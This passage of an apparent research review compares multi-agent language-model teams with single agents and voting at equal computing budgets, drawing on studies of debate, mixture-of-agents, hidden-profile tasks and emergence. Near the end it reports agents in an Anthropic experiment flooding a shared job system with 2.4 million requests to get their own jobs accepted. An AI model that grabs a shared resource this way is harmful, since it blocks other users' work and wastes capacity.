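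Some of the shared "errors" Kohli found may be reasonable readings, because people often disagree about these sentences and Kohli counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error. *Odds Law* also proves that correlation alone doesn't limit accuracy. If shared causes never push the voters below an even chance on a two-option question, a large enough vote still reaches the right answer, though it needs more voters than if their errors were independent. Adding voters can't fix the errors on questions that mislead most of them, and Kohli's panel met many such questions. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

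More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap that Kohli found. A selector that also uses the content of the answers may do better. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a majority vote among several models scored 52.2% on average, and the best single model scored 55.6%. A trained selector that used features such as the similarity of the answers and the quality of their reasoning reached 60.3%, so the answers contained useful information that the majority vote did not use.

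### Crediting the model or the checker

Suppose the 73rd of 100 runs finds the error in the proof, and a checker confirms it. On one view, the model alone deserves the credit, because the successful run wrote the whole answer without help from the other 99 and the checker added nothing to it. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that researchers widely use pass@k to measure the limits of a model's reasoning, because a single answer shows only what the model is most likely to write.

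Evidence also suggests that rare successes are often more than luck. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases. The rate was similar for problems that the model rarely solved. Epoch AI argues that if current models can come up with the right ideas for a problem even once, future models are more likely to solve it reliably.

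The opposing view attributes success to the combination of repeated attempts and a checker. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point out that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows if a single attempt has any chance of success, so with enough attempts it rewards guessing. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a small model reached 100% within 8,192 attempts. A program that picks one of 30 answers at random has a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts. This objection is weak for FrontierMath, where the answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions that nobody could guess.

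Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. The same small model solved 14.9% of another group of mathematics problems in at least one-fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise a model's accuracy on one attempt while lowering its rate of success at least once in 256 attempts, and recommends reporting both.

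How much credit the checker deserves depends partly on p. If one attempt in 20 is right (p = 0.05), picking out a right answer takes about as much information as the answers to four or five yes-or-no questions (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3), and the model has supplied everything else in what may be a long and intricate argument. If a program typed letters at random, finding one particular text of 1,000 letters would take about 4,700 such questions, so nearly all the information would come from the checker. It is therefore fair to say that the model can occasionally find the error, provided that p is well above what guessing would achieve. The ability to deliver the right answer reliably belongs to the model, the repeated attempts and the checker together.

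Under either view, communication contributed nothing, because the runs exchanged no messages. A comparison between a team and separate runs must therefore give both the same checker and the same budget. If only the team can test its answers, its lead may come entirely from the tests.

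## Whether communication helps at equal computing cost

Developers usually compare a team with one agent, or even with one short answer from one model. The team uses far more computing, so its higher score may come from the messages between agents, the extra computing, or both.

Anthropic's research system from June 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of communication from the effect of extra computing. A team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 agents as helpers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In one task, the agents had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing the work among its helpers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed. Anthropic estimates that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so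 a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Token use explained 80% of the variation on BrowseComp, but this is a correlation on a different test, so it doesn't show that tokens caused this gain. Anthropic's post compares the team only with a single agent. A single agent with four times the tokens might not use them well, because its context would fill up. A fairer comparison would be with separate agents that don't communicate, each with its own context and its own share of the companies, plus a program that joins their lists. These agents might still find most of the board members.

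### Splitting a gain into two parts

The PACE framework, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published in November 2026, sets rules for such comparisons. It measures computing resources with a "resource vector" of six quantities: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Two systems will rarely match on all six, so researchers should declare, before seeing any results, which resources they will match, and compare those separately without adding them together.

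The framework then defines the non-communicating frontier, f(B), as the highest average accuracy that any procedure without communication can reach while its average use of each resource stays within the budget B. The procedure may be one very long run, or a vote over many short runs or several long ones. The coordination effect is the team's accuracy minus f(B), and the rest of the team's gain over a single run comes from extra computing.

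In practice, researchers have to use a measured baseline in place of f(B). If the baseline stays within the team's budget, its true accuracy cannot be higher than f(B), so apart from sampling error, using it can overstate the coordination effect but not understate it.

The data from Choi and colleagues, published in *Debate or Vote* (2025), show how this works. A single run scored 0.670, the vote of five 0.747 and the debate 0.715. With the vote standing in for f(B), and with differences taken before rounding, the debate's gain splits into a coordination effect and an effect of extra computing:

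0.045 = −0.031 + 0.076

The extra computing raised the score by 7.6 percentage points, and the debate then lowered it by 3.1 points. The best method using separate runs, given the debate's whole computing budget, would score at least as high as the vote, so the true effect of coordination was −3.1 points or lower.

The debate's budget would in fact pay for many more than five votes. Suppose that K agents debate for T rounds, and that from the second round on each of them reads the others' latest answers. The number of single runs that use the same total number of tokens is

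KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single run. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), this comes to 10 + 10 = 20 runs. A comparison with only five votes is generous to the debate.

### Nine studies with stronger baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to the published results of nine studies, which cover 516 team set-ups. Five of the studies had compared the same teams with both a single run and a sampled baseline, such as a vote over several runs, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The teams beat the single run in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those they did not beat the sampled baseline.

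Only 15 of these 53 wins had been larger than chance would easily explain, so noise may account for many of the others. The 70 wins that remained do not establish that communication helps, because a sampled baseline can use far fewer tokens than the team.

Across 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and failed to beat the baseline in 74% of them. The average gap was 5.1 points against sampled baselines, but only 1.2 points where researchers had matched a specific resource, such as thinking tokens. The smaller figure comes from just two studies, but it suggests that many teams score about as well as a single agent on the same budget.

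The nine studies are not a random sample of the literature. Six of them are sceptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. The results also varied so much between studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's estimated range for a new study's result includes a benefit from teams.

Poor design may explain part of the deficit. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin et al., 2026), one of the nine studies, tested automatically designed teams. They consistently did worse than a vote over separate runs, while costing up to ten times as much. On one dataset, teams designed by experts beat the automatically designed ones and were more cost-efficient. A bad result for one team is therefore weak evidence about what a better-organized team could do.

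### The argument from the data processing inequality

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) bases it on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot increase the information the data contains about something else.

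Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. If M depends on Y only through C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It follows that the best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M. The proof works by imitation. Whatever method someone uses to get an answer from the messages, a reader of C can generate the same messages and then apply the same method. In the faulty proof, for example, an agent that has read every chapter could write the helpers' reports itself and then compare them as the lead would.

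This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but models don't, especially when the context is long or contains misleading material. If the agent works from a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more useful information than the team's messages provide. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up as a single agent's use of its context gets worse. The argument also assumes that the messages come from C alone, so it doesn't cover helpers that find web pages the single agent never opens.

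The theorem is also limited because it concerns information and ignores the work needed to use it. A mathematical statement already determines whether it is true, so in this sense a context that contains only the statement contains the answer. But a model still has to find a proof, and receiving a lemma that another agent has proved can save it work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes of his own version of the argument that a model with limited computing power can improve by computing more, and that communication is one way to use that computation. Only experiments can show whether it is a better way than voting.

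### Testing teams under a shared limit

Tran and Kiela ran such experiments with four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two tests in which each answer depends on several linked facts. One agent and five kinds of team had the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry out the steps in order, and a final model call combines their results. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams.

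| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Team with assigned roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The teams led only at the 100-token limit, where the models hardly reasoned. The single agent led at every higher limit, although the teams using debate or assigned roles had nearly caught up by 5,000 tokens. The sequential team, which most resembles a single agent thinking step by step, stayed about four points behind. This suggests that breaking one line of reasoning into messages hurts performance.

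Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue was an exception to the averages. It beat the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000. Prompting the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed much of that lead. The limits were also only maximums, so systems under the same limit could use different amounts. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible thinking as the single agent.

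To test their prediction about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better, and masking tokens had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This last test is probably the closest to a long project, where an agent's context fills up with old notes and failed attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary clutter is enough to put the team ahead.

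### One tie and one win

In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a team in which a planner sets goals, an executor acts and a critic comments when the executor gets stuck. All three roles used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Before the test, an automatic search improved the prompts, using up to the same number of model calls for the team as for a single agent.

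The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%. The team alone solved nine tasks and the single agent alone solved seven, a difference that chance easily explains. The two had equal budgets only during the search for prompts. During the test itself, the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task (32.2 compared with 18.0) to get about the same result.

The helpers had little influence. The planner's advice changed the executor's next action 14% of the time, and the critic's advice changed it 41% of the time. The search never found a useful prompt for either role, perhaps because it split its calls among three roles. With only 134 tasks, the result is compatible with a team that is anywhere from about four points worse to about seven points better. This is good evidence against a large benefit from this design but weak evidence against a small one.

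*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, May 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested debate and mixture-of-agents, a design in which several agents each write an answer, a second layer of agents reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and so on until a final agent writes the team's answer. The study used Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.

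A single run scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computing, the best vote over separate runs reached 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at around ten runs, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest set-up tested, which had five agents and four layers. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting for budgets up to about three times the computing used by a single run.

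The lead of 2.7 points is promising but uncertain. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because all the methods answered the same questions. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best of several set-ups using the same questions they reported scores on. This favours both team designs, which have two settings to vary, over voting, which has one. However, they saw a similar pattern on a second test.

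In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, also on MMLU-Pro, teams did no better than voting over separate runs. Five copies of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and scored 56.7% on 250 questions, while voting scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. That difference is within the margin of error, but a two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting using the same number of tokens, a gap well outside the margin. Debate also made the agents agree too readily. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate runs.

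Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measure computing use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts every token, including those that agents read. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate processing time. A model reads much faster than it writes, because it processes a whole prompt at once but writes one token at a time. Agents in a team spend many of their tokens reading each other's answers, so the same team appears to use less computing when the measure is time. Someone who pays for tokens and someone waiting for an answer could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

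The measure of cost probably isn't the whole explanation, since extra votes would have added little in the study by Wunderlich and colleagues. Their best teams had four layers and used a much larger model than Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's teams, which had two layers. Model size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because some mixture-of-agents set-ups were also among the most efficient options with the 8B model.

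### When the task divides well

In MMLU-Pro, every agent gets the same question and has nothing to look up. Teams may help more when agents must search, run programs or carry out a series of actions. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design on six tests of this kind, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four team designs: agents that work separately and have their outputs combined by a program, a lead agent with helpers, peers that debate, and a hybrid with a lead agent and messages between peers. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

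| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

The contrast between finance and Minecraft is the most informative. A question about a company's prospects has parts that agents can research at the same time, such as regulatory news, financial filings and the effects on operations. A single agent tended to explore these one by one and too narrowly. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps that one agent can finish in three turns: looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the object. The Minecraft teams created extra jobs, such as having a separate agent check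 an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their computing budget on messages about them.

Even in finance, most of the gain came from researching a question from several sides at once rather than from communication. Separate agents, the worst team design there, still scored about 55%, 20 points above the single agent. The best design, a lead with helpers, scored only about 8 points higher than that. It also took more turns, so some of those 8 points may come from extra computing.

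The budgets in this study were also not fully equal. All the systems had a comparable limit on the number of steps, but a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a lead 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues also estimate that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. This estimate comes from small teams, and large ones can avoid many of the extra turns by limiting which agents talk to each other.

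Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide based on six tests, and teams don't always help below it. On the command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, but a team with a lead agent did even worse.

A simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why strong agents may gain less from discussion. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, discussion lowers that share whenever

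p > a / (a + b)

Suppose one round of communication corrects 30% of the wrong agents (a = 0.3) and misleads 10% of the right ones (b = 0.1). The round then raises the share of right agents only if that share starts below a threshold of 75%. A share of 50% rises to 60%, but a share of 90% falls to 84%, because there are few wrong agents to correct and many right ones to mislead. A reliable checker raises the threshold by rejecting bad revisions, which makes b small.

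However, a checker also makes separate attempts more effective, so a team with one can still do worse than separate agents. Gloeckle and colleagues tested this on programs with machine-checked proofs, comparing separate agents with a team that split each proof into smaller goals and assigned an agent to each. Both could use the proof checker. The separate agents had up to 16 attempts of 32 turns each, while the team could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, giving the team twice as many turns in total.

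| Model | Separate agents (% solved) | Team that splits the proof (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 |

The team won with only one of the four models, and by a small margin. On harder problems, such as verifying sorting algorithms, Gloeckle and colleagues saw the team keep making progress over hundreds of model calls, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. A team also seems most likely to help on such problems, because a proof with dozens of separate goals is hard to finish in one attempt, and a team can keep the goals it has already proved.

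All these tests are small by the standards of late 2026. Their strongest models date from 2025, most of their tasks take minutes rather than days, and Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents at a time. The tests show that communication on short tasks often doesn't help enough to justify the computing it uses, but they provide much less evidence about a project too large for any single context.

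### Mixed teams and their strongest member

The teams so far have mostly been copies of one model. A team of different models might do better, because one may have knowledge that another lacks. Such a team should at least beat its strongest member working alone, unless the aim is to save money. A stricter test gives the strongest member the team's whole computing budget, to use on separate runs or on a team of its own copies.

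Anthropic's research system passed the easier test, since it beat a single Opus 4 agent and Opus 4 was its strongest member. It used more tokens than the single agent, so it is unclear whether it would pass the stricter test.

Adding weaker models can make a team much less accurate. Wunderlich and colleagues replaced some of the 70B models in their best mixture-of-agents team with the 8B version. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.6% when the small model wrote only the final answer, and to 52.9% when small models wrote all the earlier answers and the large model wrote only the final one. The large model scores 64.3% alone in a single run, so reading the weaker models' answers made it worse. A team of three large and two small models scored 67.5%, while a team of three large models with fewer layers scored 70.1% with less computation.

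Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had teams of mixed models search the web for information. Mixed teams with a lead scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2.0 points higher, which they attribute largely to the stronger member. Exceptions included a team of Anthropic models with a weak lead and strong helpers, which scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. In teams with a lead, strong helpers mattered more than a strong lead.

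Mixing models of similar strength avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that the two models' errors overlapped less than those of copies of one model, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

The case for mixed teams is stronger when the aim is to save money. The team with a Fable 5 planner and Sonnet 5 workers reaches 96% of Fable 5's solo score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. The Decoder describes another arrangement, in which Sonnet 5 does the work and calls Fable 5 for advice about once per task. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, this arrangement reaches 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost.

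Neither team beats its strongest member, so neither shows a capability that Fable 5 lacks. The teams may still be better value for money, but checking this would require results for Fable 5 alone with a budget 46% as large, and for Sonnet 5 without a planner. A user could also run the BrowseComp team twice for the price of one solo run by Fable 5, but the second run would help only if the user could recognize the better answer.

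## How to test whether an ability belongs to the group

A positive coordination effect shows that the benefits of communication outweighed its drawbacks, but not how it helped. The messages may have given agents facts they needed from one another, or they may only have made the agents reconsider their answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to test whether the team's success depends on its organisation, meaning which information each agent has and which agents it shares that information with.

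### Aggregates and emergent properties

In the modest sense used here, a group property is emergent if it depends on how the members are organised and is not a simple aggregate of their individual properties. The philosopher Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives the example of an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate separately, but they do when connected to a voltage source in the right way. Engineers can calculate the frequency from the parts and their connections, so a property can be emergent and still be explained. *Recognizing group cognition* goes further, using the same notion of emergence to argue that groups have cognitive capacities of their own.

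Wimsatt approaches emergence from the opposite direction, by setting out four conditions that a mere aggregate has to meet:

- **Swapping.** Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- **Regrouping.** Dividing the system into subsystems and putting them back together leaves the property unchanged.
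- **No interaction.** The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass meets all four conditions. A property that fails at least one is emergent to some degree. The table applies them to a vote and to the faulty proof, in which chapter two proves a lemma only for even numbers and chapter five applies it to all numbers.

| Condition | Number of votes for line 212 | Finding the error by comparing chapters |
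|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Holds: it doesn't matter who cast which vote | Fails: the two relevant reports must reach the same reader |
| Size | Holds: another vote only changes the number | Fails: without the report on chapter two, the team can't find the error at all |
| Regrouping | Holds: subtotals add up to the same total | Fails: two sub-teams that each pass on only "no error here" lose the error |
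| No interaction | Holds if the voters don't communicate | Fails: the report on chapter five reveals an error only alongside the report on chapter two |

The answers depend on what counts as a part. If the parts are copies of one model that have not read anything yet, swapping them makes no difference to the proof team either. Swapping matters only once each copy has a different chapter in its context.

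A vote count is an aggregate, but the winner can depend on how the agents are grouped. Suppose nine agents vote in three groups of three, and a lead agent hears only each group's verdict and follows the majority. If the groups split 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3 between lines 212 and 40, the lead agent picks line 212, which won two of the three groups, although line 40 has five of the nine votes.

Emergence is easy to find, since mass is the only true aggregate in Wimsatt's own table of examples. Wimsatt considers it more useful to ask how a property depends on organisation than to label it emergent. Emergence also differs from outperforming every member. Three independent voters can together be right more often than each of them alone, with no organisation beyond counting their votes.

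### Three private bits

Information theory offers a more precise way to describe what a group has and its members lack. Suppose three agents each receive a private random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer Y is whether the number of ones is odd or even. An agent that holds a 1 has no idea of the answer. Two agents that hold a 1 and a 0 are no better off, because the third bit decides the matter and could be either. With all three bits, the answer is certain:

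I(Y; X₁) = 0, I(Y; X₁, X₂) = 0, I(Y; X₁, X₂, X₃) = 1 bit

The same holds for any other single bit or pair, so someone who examined the agents one at a time or in pairs would conclude that they knew nothing useful. Information that several sources provide only jointly is called synergy. Its opposite is redundancy, which would be complete if all three agents held copies of the same bit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the example to show that the value of private evidence has to be judged jointly.

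Synergy shows that the answer is spread across the group, but it does not require the agents to communicate. Each agent could pass its bit to a small program that adds them up. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's framework, this still counts as a non-communicating procedure because no model reads another's output. A team that discussed its bits could do no better than the program, so its coordination effect would be at most zero.

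### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in group behaviour. Ten agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

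If the target is 203, the group can't win the game unless some agents guess differently from others, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. When all the agents respond to the feedback in the same way, their total also tends to swing between too high and too low.

The test has five steps:

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from every guess. For a target of 203 the share is 20.3, so a guess of 25 becomes +4.7. These deviations add up to the group's error.
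2. Sort each agent's deviations, and the group's errors, into low and high values.
3. For each pair of agents, measure how well their present guesses predict their next ones, and split this information into four parts: what only one agent's guess reveals, what only the other's reveals, what both reveal (redundancy), and what they reveal only together (synergy).
4. For the whole group, calculate how well the present error V predicts the next one, and subtract what each agent's guess predicts separately:

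   S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent k now; V next)

A positive S means that the whole predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of its parts do. Repeating the calculations on scrambled records helps check whether the agents are coordinating. Swapping guesses among agents within a round destroys any stable roles, while shifting the agents' records in time preserves each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents. If the coordination is genuine, the original records should score higher than the scrambled ones.

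The scrambling is needed because short records can appear to show synergy by chance. Swapping guesses within a round is also a statistical version of Wimsatt's swapping condition. If the swap changes the result, it matters which agent did what.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the game's instructions. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

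With all groups pooled, both synergy measures were higher than in scrambled records under all three prompts. Results for individual groups were less clear. Synergy between pairs was statistically significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence from that measure depends on pooling the groups.

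Agents given the third prompt also had the most distinct and stable roles, and their groups were the only ones in which three agents' guesses together reliably predicted the group's next error. Three agents' guesses predicted no more than those of the best pair among them, though, so the coordination seems to have been simple. In a stricter analysis, which sorted values into three levels and allowed for how independent guessers would behave, only the third prompt's groups still showed significant synergy.

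Yet success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This makes sense in a game where the agents must aim for the same total while making different guesses. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

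A single agent would almost certainly do at least as well as Riedl's groups, and Riedl does not claim otherwise. If one agent chose the whole total, anywhere from 0 to 500, it could find the target in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The test can show that a group's members have adjusted to one another, but it doesn't show that the group can do anything one agent can't.

### When the decisive facts are split

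Hidden-profile tasks, which social psychologists devised in the 1980s, connect organisation to success more directly. As in Anthropic's test of four-agent groups, the shared facts favour a wrong option and the private facts together favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of the human studies, which found that groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones. They also chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

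In Anthropic's test, agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Each model was tested over 400 episodes. Only the groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did better than the 50% expected from chance, scoring about 85%. The other groups had all the information they needed, in a form that a single agent could easily use, but the shared facts still misled them.

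In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the team's members the same and changed how they were organised. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B worked on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, under different rules about what they could send each other. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one run would be right if the team's tokens were used for separate runs that each saw one member's facts.

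| Organisation | Correct (%) | At least one separate run correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared message board | 36.9 | 70.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1 | 73.2 |
| Each agent forwards only its private facts | 95.9 | 64.9 |

The perfect selector in the last column is a demanding baseline. A vote or a judge can never beat it, because they can only choose among the answers that separate runs have written. A team that beats it must have produced right answers through its exchanges. Teams that forwarded facts beat it by 31 percentage points. Teams that used ordinary debate did not, because agents sent conclusions drawn from partial evidence, and other agents adopted them without getting the facts behind them.

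This is emergence in Wimsatt's sense, since the same four agents went from 37% to 96% when only the rules of communication changed. But the achievement is modest, because a single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%. The messages did little more than get the facts to an agent that could use them, and a program that copied every fact into one context would have done about as well.

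When the material is too large for one agent to read, it can't all be copied into a single context. In DocSweep, a task by He and colleagues, the answer is spread over such a collection of documents. Four agents that organised themselves scored 20.0%, partly because they opened the same documents. When three agents divided the reading and a fourth combined their findings, the score rose to 93.0%. Simply pooling the text in one context could not have replaced this division of work.

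### A placebo for messages

A team can also beat separate runs on a hidden-profile task without using the facts in its messages. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) treats a vote among independent agents as the natural comparison here, because one agent asked repeatedly would still lack the clues that the others hold. But the vote is very easy to beat if the facts that all the agents start with mislead every voter.

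Sajjadi Mohammadabadi showed this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choosing among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right candidate. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 7.7% for a vote of five and 1.0% for a vote of thirty. The vote of thirty used nearly as many tokens as the debate, and compared with it, communication added 17 percentage points.

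Sajjadi Mohammadabadi undermined this interpretation with a placebo debate, in which every message from a peer was replaced with one from a different problem, cut or repeated to the same length. These agents scored 24.8%, higher than agents in the real debate and about the same as choosing randomly among the four candidates. A single agent given all the evidence scored 92.5%.

Irrelevant messages probably did better because they disrupted a shared mistake that the real messages reinforced. Even random answers would have been an improvement on that mistake. In the logs, most agents started by choosing the decoy. When all four peers named it too, an agent in the real debate abandoned it only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% under placebo. The agents also revealed too little, since at least one of them left out some of its private criteria in 94% of problems.

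The placebo was imperfect. It used 48% more tokens than the real debate, and the same four candidate names appeared in every problem, so its messages may have pushed agents towards other candidates. But the result still shows that beating a vote, even on nearly equal budgets, doesn't prove that a team has pooled its knowledge.

### Forty-five agents and 266 flaws

In Anthropic's search for software flaws, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while separate agents found only 21. But the team had more tokens and a wider area to search, and its advantage seemed to disappear when Anthropic adjusted for both, so the difference is probably not strong evidence of a group ability.

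The total number of flaws found is close to an aggregate of individual results, because the agents did not depend on one another's finds. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. The agents did have some organisation, however. They built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent then decided which flaws were valid and new.

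Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the separate agents found nine that the team missed. This suggests that the two methods complement each other, but it doesn't show whether the forum helped. Testing that would require 45 agents with the same freedom to search and the same token budget, but no forum. The choice of model also seems to have mattered a great deal. The team that found 266 flaws ran on Claude Mythos Preview, while a team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

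### Changing the size of the group

Researchers can test Wimsatt's size condition directly by adding members and watching for more than a change in amount. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) did this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if they match and lose points if they don't, and each remembers its last five encounters. To simulate very large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every possible history, and drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

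Groups usually agreed on one word, but the agents' initial preferences often didn't predict which one. Interaction could strengthen a preference, create one among neutral agents or reverse one. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups of up to five kept that preference, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A simple vote on initial preferences would have made "straight" more certain to win as the group grew, which is the opposite of what happened.

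The reversal is possible because an agent with no history may choose differently from one that has seen both words. In a small group, an early chance lead spreads quickly, so the outcome mostly reflects the agents' first choices. In a larger group, both words stay in use for longer, and a slight bias in how agents respond to mixed histories can build up and decide the outcome. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a result at one group size is weak evidence about another.

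Group size also affects practical work, though the effect can differ with newer models. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes accepted into the main version fell steeply as the groups grew, because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by each keeping largely to their own files, which made the work closer to an aggregate. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Better coordination did not produce better games, which were bad in every case.

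### Emergent failures

Organisation can also create failures that no member would produce alone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs. Each agent sent requests up to 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's requests got in the way of the others', so this failure violates Wimsatt's no-interaction condition as clearly as successful teamwork does.

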